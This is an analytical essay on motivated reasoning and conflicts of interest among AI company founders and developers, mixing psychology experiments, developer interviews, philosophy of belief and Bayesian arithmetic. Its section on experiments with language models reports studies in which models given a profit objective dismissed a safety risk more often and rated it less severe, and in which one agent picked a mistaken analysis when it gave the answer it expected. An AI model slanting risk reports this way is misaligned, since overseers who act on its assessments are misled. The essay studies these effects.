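Different priors can't explain why the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses were so far apart in the lawsuit experiments, because the students were assigned their roles at random. They had no prior beliefs about the accident, and any general views about motorcyclists or judges would have been about as common among plaintiffs as among defendants.

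In another approach, researchers ask people for a number that they think the true value of some quantity is equally likely to be above or below. They then send each person a message saying that the true value is above, or below, that number, without revealing whether the message is accurate. Since the person thought both directions equally likely, the direction gives no clue to whether the message is true. Yet Little and Nunnari report that people tend to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they want.

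Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so an unbiased person should reach the same belief whatever order they learn the facts in. But if one fact gives people a reason to want a particular answer, learning it first may change how they treat everything that follows.

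Their first experiment used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both main parties. Participants saw reasons for or against a proposition and learned which party's politicians had endorsed it. An endorsement from their own party influenced how they planned to vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. The endorsement mattered no more when it came before the reasons than when it came after. Both results are what we would expect from people who trust their own party's judgement, so the experiment found no sign of motivated reasoning.

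In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the relevant information, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. This larger difference is good evidence that knowing which side they would argue changed how people read. About half of the increase had already appeared in the beliefs they reported as they read.

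This result supports the worry of the head of Giving What We Can that people who always argue one side can end up believing it more than they should. Little and Nunnari also speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, since they spend more time arguing. The same could be true of executives who regularly defend their company's strategy in public. But the experiment measured the effect of a single argument that participants had no other reason to care about. Participants also all received the same information, so the experiment could not measure bias that comes from choosing what to read.

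*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new evidence with what Bayes' rule would recommend. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the recommended belief, and there was little evidence that their skill magnified political bias. This counts against the worry that intelligence worsens motivated reasoning by making people better at inventing justifications. A strong argument from someone at an AI company is therefore not suspicious merely because that person is good at arguing.

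### How AI developers judge risk

There is much less evidence about AI developers. The most direct is in *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM. Each worked on an agentic product, which uses an AI model to take actions with some independence, such as searching a company's records or running commands on its computers. The researchers gave each developer five risks, drawn at random from those the developer had called relevant, and asked them to rank the risks and explain the order.

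The developers mostly gave high priority to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after release, and 11 the consequences of breaking regulations. They paid less attention to wider social risks such as job losses. One developer gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

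Safeguards also competed with other work. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort involved, and 12 said safeguards could make the agent less capable or useful. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for some risks, often because another team had built the part that caused them.

Commercial interests would produce this pattern if they affected which questions developers asked. But a developer can also sensibly concentrate on faults she can fix and leave unemployment to the government, and she can rank a risk low on a list of things to fix without thinking it unlikely or harmless. The study had no comparison group of people who understood the products but had no stake in them, so it can't show how much the developers' interests changed the ranking. Some developers gave a risk higher priority because they did not yet know how to prevent it, which is evidence against bias,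 since people looking for reasons to carry on would be tempted to ignore such a risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues argue that developers who write one for their own model are liable to set out to demonstrate that the model is safe, rather than to find out whether it is. They call this "an example of motivated reasoning". They base the argument on general psychology and did not measure bias in any company's safety case. Their 66% estimate for the possibility that evaluators bias their tests under pressure came from repeatedly asking a language model, so it is weak evidence about real evaluators.

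Their work on confidence shows why a small bias could matter. They examined part of a safety case that had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the developers need to be about 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Now suppose wishful thinking leads them to put 99.3% on components that deserve only 97%, an error that wouldn't look bad in any single component. They should then be only about 81% sure of the whole (0.97⁷), and the argument is nearly four times as likely to fail as they believe.

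Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people other than the developers, inside and outside the company, the job of finding flaws. They compare the developers to a defence lawyer and the challengers to a prosecutor, and expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

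The lawsuit experiments suggest a limit to this remedy. Plaintiffs and defendants had opposite biases and still failed to agree in about a third of pairs. In court, a judge decides between the two sides. Barrett and colleagues expect a company's executives to decide whether to release a model, but executives usually share the developers' interest in releasing it.

Outside reviewers may also inherit a bias if they rely on evidence that insiders gathered. Autor describes an experiment in which people playing detectives questioned suspects after hearing that either 80% or 20% of suspects were guilty. Other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detectives had expected guilt, and 30% when the detectives had expected innocence. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the detectives had only an expectation,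 not a stake in the outcome. Still, the result suggests that reviewers need to run their own tests as well as check the developers'.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can give an AI model exactly the same evidence many times and change only its instructions, which they can't do with a person. One study did this with eight language models from different companies. The results are about models, so they don't show what a human employee with shares would do.

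Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products and reviewed one document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for alerting the board. In some trials, the instructions also said that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. The instructions didn't tell it to play down risks, and they warned against both raising false alarms and missing real dangers.

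Across 3,600 trials, this profit objective made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. The share of judgements that recommended telling the board about it fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the same problems as less severe. They almost always mentioned the risk in their written reasoning, but with the profit objective they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it and less often argued that acting early would save money.

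The effect varied widely. Two models became more than 15 points more likely to dismiss the risk, while three hardly changed. No model dismissed clear and serious dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its instructions.

It is debatable whether this counts as motivated reasoning. A model told to pursue profit may just be following instructions when it reports fewer problems. In reply, So argues that if the models were only following instructions, an equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety should have made a difference, yet it made almost none. But the models may already have been prioritising safety, in which case the instruction would add little. The lower severity ratings are better evidence for So's interpretation, since an instruction to care about profit doesn't make an accident less serious. However, So acknowledges that a model might have taken "severity" to include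 the effect on the business.

To separate bias from prior belief, Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, asked AI agents to analyse invented medical records and decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. He labelled the exposure as alcohol in some cases and COVID-19 vaccination in others, but the records were otherwise identical. The agents had already indicated that they thought alcohol was much more likely to be the cause.

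In one set of records, the exposure caused cancer, but an agent could make the harm seem smaller by wrongly adjusting for things measured afterwards, such as follow-up visits. In another set, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake made it look harmful. An agent that honestly thought vaccine records needed this adjustment would be expected to make it in both sets, while one looking for a particular answer would be expected to make it only where it supported that answer.

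One agent, GLM-5.2, came close to the second pattern. When the exposure was harmful, it ended its analysis with the mistaken adjustment in 52% of the vaccine trials and 4% of the alcohol trials. When the exposure was harmless, it did so in 4% of the vaccine trials and 22% of the alcohol trials. It tended to stop on the mistaken analysis when that analysis gave the answer it had expected. Two other agents showed a similar reversal, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Yang calls the evidence suggestive. The agents had nothing to gain from either answer, so the evidence concerns a preference for what they already believed.

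Clearer instructions reduced the problem. With the original instructions, GLM-5.2 concluded in every alcohol trial that the harmful exposure caused cancer, but it did so in only 12% of vaccine trials. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when he also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure.

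## Whether a motive can count against an argument

Suppose the founder of an AI company argues that her company makes an AI catastrophe less likely, and a critic replies that she owns billions of dollars in its shares. The lawsuit experiments make it plausible that the shares have influenced her. But the critic has not found a false premise or a bad inference in her argument, so the founder can fairly ask how her shares are relevant to whether it is sound.

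### Biased and right

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. The arguer's motive affects neither condition, so a critic who treats a motive as a refutation commits the genetic fallacy.

Lewis accepts this in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, but he points out that listeners judge the person making an argument as well as the argument itself. He credits another effective altruist, Stefan Schubert, with one reason this is sensible. We normally treat a person's saying something as evidence that it is true, and learning that the speaker is biased can cancel that evidence. The critic's remark doesn't weaken the founder's argument, but it gives listeners less reason to take her word for anything.

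Lewis gives the example of a friendly Christian apologist who explains to an undecided listener why the balance of reasons clearly favours belief in God. Each reason may be good, but her selection probably favours her own side, so the listener learns little about where the balance lies. Lewis thinks the listener should partly discount her case even if he finds it persuasive.

The apologist filters the evidence, and a small example shows how much filtering can matter. Suppose ten facts bear on whether the founder's company reduces the danger from AI. Six of them favour her claim if the company does reduce it, and four if it doesn't. She tells a journalist four facts, all true and all in her favour.

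If she drew the four at random, the chance that all of them would favour her was 1 in 14 if her claim is true and 1 in 210 if it is false, so hearing them should multiply the journalist's odds on her claim by 15. But if she picked them because they were favourable, she could have found four in either case, so hearing them should not change his odds.

Checking the four facts won't help the journalist, since they are all true. He needs to know how she chose them, and her motive is evidence about that. He can also ask her for a fifth favourable fact, which in this example she could produce only if her claim were true. Real disputes are never this clear-cut, but an advocate who soon runs out of good reasons still gives her listener some evidence against her claim.

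The founder may not know that she is filtering. If she looked harder for good news than for bad over several years, she could honestly tell the journalist everything she remembers and still give him a slanted selection.

### What the listener can check

Motive matters least when the listener can check the whole argument. If a mathematician will win a prize for proving a theorem, a reader who can follow every line of the proof has no reason to care about the prize, because nothing the mathematician left out could make a valid proof invalid. The prize matters only to readers who can't follow the proof and must take someone's word for it. A judgement about the balance of reasons is different, because a single omitted fact can reverse it.

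Arguments about AI strategy depend on estimates, even though they sometimes look like proofs. Suppose the founder thinks her company has a 30% chance of leading the industry, and that its leadership would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. She also thinks its entry adds two points of risk by making its competitors hurry. On these estimates, the company lowers the risk by one point overall (0.3 × 10 − 2).

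Anyone can check the arithmetic, but if the right figures are a 20% chance of leading and three points of added risk, the company raises the risk by one point. Both sets of figures sound reasonable, and an outsider has little evidence for choosing between them. A modest bias in the two estimates would be enough to make a harmful company appear helpful.

Motive therefore matters a good deal for this kind of argument, but it matters more for the parts that outsiders can't check directly. If the founder says that her company's model passed a safety test, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, but nobody can directly test her claim that a more reckless company would have taken her company's place. A critic who brings up her shares should say which of her estimates they may have affected.

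It is harder for the founder to decide whether to believe herself than for a listener to decide whether to believe her. A listener can discount what she says and consult someone else, but she is judging her own reasoning. If owning shares has made weak reasons look strong to her, they will probably look strong again when she rereads them.

Marcus Abramovitch suggested a partial remedy in a comment on Rowe's post about Anthropic. He proposed that people who have gained power describe their situation to someone intelligent whom they trusted before they had it, and who has no incentive to agree with them. This gives the founder a second opinion, but the friend would need to look at some of the evidence independently, because otherwise that opinion would rest only on what she chose to share.

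### Beliefs with suspect origins

Philosophers distinguish what causes a belief from what justifies it, although one fact can do both. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom has a baby boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is a good reason for it. The founder's shares might cause her to believe that her company makes AI safer, but they are not a reason to believe it.

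*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses causes like these, which affect a belief without bearing on its truth. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, essentially on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean from statements true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

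Upbringing, education and chance influence nearly everything people believe. If every such influence made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational. But some influences, such as brainwashing, clearly give people reason to doubt what they believe. The question is whether the founder's wealth is one of these. Suppose she reads about the lawsuit experiments and realises that she might not believe in her company if she owned less of it.

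**Can she ignore it?** Vavova attributes this view to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. It has two premises:

1. What someone should believe depends only on the evidence and arguments about the matter itself.
2. How she came to believe it is not evidence about the matter itself.

So if the founder's reasons are good, she can keep her belief and consider herself lucky that her interests led her to the truth. Vavova replies that the first premise has absurd results. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that it is, even though the hypnotist's actions have no bearing on where the capital is. The founder has a similar problem, because her shares may have affected her judgement of whether her reasons are good.

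Permissivists hold that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. They might argue that if the founder's belief is one of the rational ones, it doesn't matter that she would have reached another without her shares. Vavova answers that permissivists still expect people to meet their own standards, and an irrelevant influence can make someone break them. For example, the founder might refuse to believe that a competitor's model is safe until outsiders have tested it, but accept her own staff's word that hers is safe. She would then be irrational by her own standards, even if she could rationally have adopted different ones.

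Vavova reports White's view that learning where a belief came from matters only when it reveals something else that should worry us, such as disagreement among people who are equally able and informed. On this view, the founder should ask what capable people without shares believe. If many of them reject her conclusion, that should trouble her, but her wealth gives her no further reason for doubt.

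This is good practical advice, but it wouldn't help the founder if everyone who understood the technology owned shares in it. There might then be no disagreement for her to notice, and she would still have reason to worry. Vavova makes the same point about a dictator who has brainwashed everyone into agreeing with him. White could reply that people who understood the technology but owned no shares would disagree if they existed. But Vavova thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since the worry is that the founder's actual belief may have come from an unreliable process.

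Vavova's own answer begins with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in.

You can't reassure yourself by thinking, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that assumes the belief that is in doubt. One of the experimenters could dismiss the same worry about herself, though, because she has no particular reason to think anyone primed her, whereas there is a 50% chance that you were primed.

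Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. So the founder can't argue that her company makes AI safer, that she believes it does, and that her shares therefore haven't misled her. She has to set aside her case for the company and ask how reliable someone in her position is likely to be.

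The lawsuit experiments give the founder an independent reason for doubt, since they show how stakes affect people's judgement without assuming anything about AI. They also show the direction of the error, which is more than Vavova's principle requires. Someone who learns only that an unknown influence has affected an unknown belief may have no idea how to correct it, but the founder can suspect that she judges her company too favourably. How much she should worry depends on how well the students' results apply to founders.

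Vavova also describes evidence that could ease this kind of worry. Cohen would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt their teacher's opinions uncritically. The founder could similarly look for evidence that her stake has affected her less than it affects most people. It would help if she had written a detailed argument for her strategy before she could expect to gain from it, but her present confidence would not help, because a biased founder would feel it too.

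Critics sometimes ask for more than this, objecting that the founder can't prove that money hasn't influenced her. Vavova considers a principle of this kind, that people should doubt any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. She rejects it because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once. For example, we can't prove that we aren't brains in vats without relying on the experiences that the vat would be producing. A regulator may still reasonably demand independent proof before letting a company release a model, but that rule governs what to permit, not what the founder should believe.

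Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as a referee's duty to be impartial. On this definition, owning shares is not itself a bias, and the founder is biased only if she consistently departs from how she ought to judge. Even a biased founder will sometimes reach the same conclusion as an unbiased one, just as a coin weighted towards heads will sometimes land heads when a fair coin would have too.

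But to say that the founder has departed from the right judgement, a critic usually needs a view about what that judgement is. Kelly argues that people's opinions on a topic shape their opinions about who is biased on it, and that this is partly rational. Someone who already thinks the founder's company is dangerous will naturally see her optimism as bias, while her colleagues will see it as good sense. A charge of bias that rests only on her conclusion therefore adds little to the disagreement about that conclusion. Evidence such as whether she formed the belief before she acquired the shares is more useful because both sides can accept it.

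Kelly's book also examines the introspection illusion as a source of the bias blind spot, people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. The founder would probably find no greed in her own mind even if her shares had swayed her, so she may wrongly take finding none as proof that she is impartial.

A person can also investigate further instead of dropping the belief or ignoring the worry. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that people have a reason to do this in "gray cases", where learning about a belief's origin is troubling but does not justify giving the belief up. This fits a founder who is unsure how far the experiments apply to her. She could keep her belief for now and pay people with no shares to look for the weakest estimate in her argument. The harder her next decision is to reverse, the less sense it makes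 to act before they report.

### "Just argue the object point"

Some effective altruists think debates should stay on the "object level", meaning the claim rather than the person making it. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained about this norm in a comment on Rowe's post. He wrote that people put no weight on conflicts of interest even when a speaker has a huge amount to gain, and tell anyone who mentions one to "just argue the object point". He added that he had felt a little of the corrupting influence himself after gaining a tiny amount of power in his field.

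The commenter dan.pandori replied that arguing the point itself is useful, and that pointing out who is making the argument sometimes is too. He doubted the norm was as strict as Laing claimed, since he saw people accuse AI researchers of abandoning safety in every discussion of OpenAI's origins. He asked Laing for examples of anyone objecting. Tristan Katz suggested the norm was a reaction to a habit on the political left of refusing to listen to people because of the groups they are associated with. He agreed with Laing but warned against black-and-white thinking.

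Laing later clarified that he still wanted people to argue about the question itself, but to give somewhat less weight to the opinions of those with money or power at stake. His main example was Anthropic's decision to replace a safety plan that had clear red lines with one he considered vague. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to one of the company's founders, had defended the change. Laing found this defence less compelling than Karnofsky's usual arguments, and was persuaded by a critic's objections to the new plan.

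In this example, Laing judged Karnofsky's arguments as well as his interest. The marriage might explain why someone who usually argues well had argued badly, but Laing had to examine the arguments themselves to decide that Karnofsky had. The interest would have mattered more if Laing couldn't assess the arguments and was deciding whether to rely on Karnofsky's judgement.

Other commenters disagreed about how to recognise corruption. Ben West said he knew of few people whom AI money had corrupted, and that the usual examples seemed to be people who had always wanted profit or held unusual views. calebp replied that if intelligent effective altruists became corrupted, they would still seem thoughtful and give reasons that were hard to dismiss quickly, so West's standard of evidence might miss most real cases. West answered that this singled out one hypothesis without evidence. He said most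 of the people he knew who regretted working on AI capabilities reported that they had known they disagreed with their leaders but had thought leaving would be worse.

Both have a point. If corrupted and uncorrupted people would give equally thoughtful reasons, then thoughtful reasons should neither reassure nor alarm a listener. The listener needs evidence that would differ between the two groups, such as whether the person's views changed after the money arrived. West's examples qualify because they concern what people believed beforehand, but they rest on his impressions of a handful of people.

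Even a listener who is fairly sure that someone is biased has reasons to keep talking. The listener might learn something or discover that the person isn't biased after all. Lewis adds that third parties may be listening and that discussion may be the best hope of changing the biased person's mind. But he accepts that it can be reasonable to ignore a biased source. Once discounted for bias, its arguments may be worth too little to justify the risk of discounting them by the wrong amount, and a listener with limited time may learn more from someone impartial.

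Accusing people of bias is a separate decision, and Lewis sees several difficulties with it. Almost anything can bias someone, so the accused can easily make a counter-accusation. The exchange can become personal, as in "You only care about climate change because you are sleeping with an ecologist." The dispute is also hard to settle, since the accused can protest, as Oliver might, that the belief came first.

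A critic can avoid much of this by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on the founder's judgement. Telling her "You only believe that because of your shares" invites her to defend her character. It is more useful to ask how she estimated her company's effect on its competitors, and whether anyone without shares has checked the figure. She can answer both questions whether or not she is biased.

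## How far a self-serving conclusion should lower confidence in it

A founder's shares in her company give a journalist reason to discount her claim that the company makes an AI catastrophe less likely. How much he should discount it depends on how often someone in her position would make the claim if it were false. If he can guess that, he can use Bayes' rule to calculate the discount.

### What her word is worth

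Call her claim C. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

P(C | E) is the probability of C once the journalist has learned E, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. E is only the fact that the founder concluded C. Any reasons the journalist can check for himself are further evidence.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that he thought C was 30% likely before he heard from the founder, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a disinterested reasoner affirms C 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the founder reasons like that, her conclusion raises the odds to 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%.

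An interested reasoner affirms C 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. That likelihood ratio is only about 1.36, so her conclusion raises the probability of C from 30% to 37%. She is more likely than the disinterested reasoner to affirm C when it is true, but her conclusion is weak evidence because she also affirms C so often when it is false.

The journalist usually won't know which kind of reasoner the founder is, since plenty of people own shares and still judge well. If he thinks the two kinds are equally likely, he can average their rates. The founder then affirms C 87.5% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, which brings the journalist's confidence in C to 45%.

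That is lower than 50%, the midpoint between 63% and 37%, because her answer is also evidence of whether she is interested. Interested reasoners affirm C 77.5% of the time overall and disinterested ones only 38%, so once she has affirmed it, the chance that she is an interested reasoner rises from 50% to 67%.

The less likely her claim was to begin with, the more suspicious it makes her look. If the journalist had given C only a 5% chance, hearing her affirm it would raise the chance that she is the interested kind to 76%. If he had given it 90%, the figure would be 56%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) illustrates the same effect with text messages. A text asking for money may make someone worry about the relative who sent it, but the same text from an acquaintance looks like a scam. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people do at first trust a source less when it vouches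 for something improbable.

In all these cases, C ends up more likely than it was before she spoke. Learning about the founder's bias makes her word weaker evidence, or no evidence at all, so it moves the journalist back towards his prior but not below it. In the extreme case, she would affirm C whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior unchanged.

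This is easy to miss because learning about a bias often feels like evidence against the claim. If the journalist took the founder for a disinterested expert and then found out about her shares, his confidence in C should drop from 63% to 37%, but this only reverses most of the increase her opinion had caused. A colleague who had never heard of the founder should not become more doubtful about C on learning that a shareholder believes it.

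### When a weak case counts against its conclusion

An actor's support for a self-serving conclusion can lower the conclusion's probability only if the actor would be more likely to say what she said if it were false than if it were true. This can happen once a journalist assessing her claim considers how good her case is, as well as which side she takes.

Suppose an interested founder who affirms C can back it with a strong argument 80% of the time if C is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If she gives a strong argument, confidence in C rises to 61%, almost as high as if a disinterested reasoner had affirmed C without an argument. If she gives a weak one, confidence falls to 14%, because she had every reason to find a strong argument and didn't.

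Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested it with a game about five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long. Participants judged whether the sticks averaged more than five inches. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each could reveal one. One contestant won if the participant decided the average was longer, and the other won if the participant decided it was shorter.

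Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. If he picked it at random, it slightly supports his case, because it is above the midpoint. But if he picked the longest, the other four are no longer than six inches. If every length from one to six is equally likely, those four average 3.5 inches, and the expected average of all five is 4. On the same assumptions, a seven-inch stick would also count against him, and only a stick of about eight inches or more would help his case.

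Before judging, participants looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show. Of the 723 people in the analysis, 485 expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other 238, the average stayed at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not randomly assign these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking. Still, the pattern is what one would predict if people draw the inference only when they think it applies.

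A weak argument for a conclusion should lower confidence in it most when the advocate has the means to find good evidence. Barnett and colleagues mention the related case of faint praise, in which someone recommends James only for his handwriting. The recommendation is damning if the person knows James well, but not if they have only seen his letters. A weak argument from a student likewise tells a journalist little about the conclusion, but he should become more doubtful if a company with hundreds of researchers and a large communications budget can offer nothing better.

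### When silence counts against it

An advocate can also leave out evidence. Milgrom analysed a salesman who can reveal or conceal each fact he knows about his product but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test his claims. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, she should assume the worst about it, so the salesman should reveal everything.

Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10 and the buyer treats silence as a sign of average quality (5.5). Every salesman whose product has a grade of 6 or more will then reveal it. The remaining silent salesmen have grades of 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 will reveal theirs as well. This continues until only the salesman with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking.

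Milgrom proves the general result by comparing averages. The salesman could always reveal everything if withholding facts would lower the buyer's estimate of the product, so her estimate after hearing him is never lower than it would be on the full facts. But a buyer who understands his motives is right on average, so the two estimates must have the same average over all the products he might be selling. Since the first is never lower than the second, they must be equal in every case, and he gains nothing by concealment.

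Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks his best ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he chose. Similarly, if the founder had room for three arguments in her newspaper column and the third is weak, she probably had no good ones left.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) describe an experiment in which one player could disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as expected, but many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback. A company that publishes only its favourable results may therefore be trusted more than it should be.

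Milgrom's result depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has information to withhold. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality. His silence could also mean that the test was inconclusive, so the buyer judges it less harshly than she would if she knew he had a result.

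How much the founder's failure to publish evidence should count against C depends largely on whether good evidence could exist. Suppose a study could settle whether C is true, and she would publish it only if it supported her. If there is a 90% chance that she has such a study, her failure to publish one lowers the probability of C from 30% to 4%. If the chance is only 20%, it lowers the probability to 26%. The journalist should be suspicious if her company has released a model without publishing the results of its safety tests, because it almost certainly has some. Her failure to prove that a more reckless company would have taken her company's place should count for much less, since nobody could run the experiment.

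### Conclusions against interest

Now suppose the founder examines the question and rejects C. An interested reasoner rejects C 5% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of one to six. The probability of C therefore falls from 30% to about 7%. A disinterested reasoner's rejection would lower it only to 10%.

The same bias that makes her approval weak evidence makes her disapproval stronger evidence than an impartial person's. Her "yes" raises C from 30% to 37%, and her "no" lowers it to 7%. The two changes balance out because she says "yes" 77.5% of the time. If the journalist weights 37% and 7% by how often he will hear each answer, he gets 30%.

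A conclusion against interest is strong evidence because the person would rarely reach it if it were wrong. Any other reason she might have for rejecting C weakens that evidence. She may have fallen out with her cofounders, or she may own shares in a rival, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Suppose founders with a grudge reject C 20% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A rejection from one of them would lower the probability of C only to 18%. The journalist therefore has to consider everything the founder stands to gain or lose, including the attention that a dramatic change of mind can bring.

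He should also ask whether the admission did her any harm. Barnett and colleagues point out that when listeners are unsure about a speaker's agenda, the speaker may avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral. A founder could similarly admit to small faults to gain trust on large questions. If everyone already knew about the faults, admitting them is no evidence of candour.

Most real statements are only partly self-serving. In the last section's example, the founder thought her company lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point overall, even after counting the two points it added by making competitors hurry. The journalist can more readily believe that the company adds *at least* two points of risk this way than that it lowers the risk overall, because only the second claim serves the founder.

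### Ten people with the same shares

The journalist can count the agreement of ten interested people as ten separate pieces of evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. In that case, multiplying the odds of C by 1.36 ten times would raise its probability from 30% to 90%. According to *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, independence requires each source to respond to the fact it reports on and to be unaffected by what the others report. Ten colleagues who own the same shares and have lunch together don't meet this condition.

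At the other extreme, whatever makes one of them wrongly affirm C makes them all do so. Hearing from the other nine then adds no evidence, and confidence in C stays at 37%.

The real situation is probably somewhere in between, but the ten people's agreement can then be even weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's culture and shares lead everyone to affirm C whether or not it is true. Otherwise, each person thinks independently and affirms C 87.5% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false. Overall, each person still affirms C 95% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false. But if all ten affirm it, the probability of C rises to only about 33%. Their unanimity is less convincing than one person's word because it suggests that the common pressure is at work.

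On this model, a single open dissenter would make the other nine much more persuasive, since it would show that staff were thinking for themselves. In real companies, an occasional dissenter can survive even where most people conform. But the journalist should still be more impressed by a large majority at a company where some people disagree in public than at one where nobody does. Finding two independent people with no stake would help him even more. If both affirmed C, his confidence in it would rise to 87%.

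### Judging one's own conclusion

The founder also has to decide what to believe. The journalist could set her word aside and return to what he thought before, but it is less obvious where she should start, because she may have believed in her company for as long as she can remember.

The founder can start from an estimate she wrote down before she had any stake. If she has none, she could start from how often claims like hers are true. In the earlier example with 100 options, the researcher's favourite had an 11% chance of being best for the world and a 92% chance of being above average. The founder should therefore start with much less confidence that running her company is the *best* thing she could do than that it does some good.

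For a claim like C, I think her best starting point is usually what well-informed people without a stake believe. She should use a typical view among them, not search for the one closest to hers. She should also check where they got their opinions. If her own essays persuaded them, she would be counting her reasoning twice, once in the prior and again as evidence.

She can then add the evidence that doesn't depend on her judgement. If outsiders have repeated her company's safety tests, she can give the results as much weight as anyone else would. She should give very little weight to the fact that she finds the whole case convincing, because she would probably find it convincing even if C were false.

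Once she has corrected an estimate for bias, she should not correct it for the same bias again. She had estimated a 30% chance that her company would lead the industry, then lowered it to 20% because she suspected she was too optimistic. This reduces the company's expected benefit from one percentage point to zero. If she then argues that the true benefit must be negative because she is biased, she has corrected for her optimism about leadership twice. She can still ask whether she underestimated the harm from making competitors hurry, since that is a separate estimate.

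The journalist can make the same kind of mistake. On learning about her shares, he might cut his prior from 30% to 20% and then also give her word less weight because she owns them. He would end up at 25%, below where he started, although he has learned only that a shareholder believes in her company.

A subtler mistake is to count the founder's claim as evidence that she is biased, then use that higher chance of bias to reweigh the same claim. The journalist correctly put C at 45% and the chance that she is the interested kind at 67%. Suppose he now repeats the calculation, starting with a 67% chance of bias instead of even odds. That would put C at 42% and the chance of bias at 81%. If he kept going, his confidence in C would fall toward 37% and he would become nearly certain that she was biased, without learning anything new.

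People who judge a source partly by whether it agrees with them are liable to get caught in this loop. Charges of bias can then entrench the accuser's own views, a danger Lewis raised in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated people who decide how far to trust a source by comparing its claims with their own beliefs. They describe some earlier results for this approach as disastrous. Their own results were somewhat more encouraging, although they found them hard to interpret. It is safer to judge the founder's reliability by something other than C, such as how her past forecasts turned out.

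### Should the heuristic change beliefs or only prompt a check?

All these figures depend on error rates that nobody has measured. The lawsuit experiments showed that a stake can shift people's estimates of a court award, but not how often a founder would affirm C if it were false. The journalist has to guess that rate, and his guess greatly affects the result. The table keeps his prior at 30% and assumes that the founder affirms C 95% of the time when it is true.

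| How often she affirms C when it is false | Probability of C if she affirms it | Probability of C if she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 4% |
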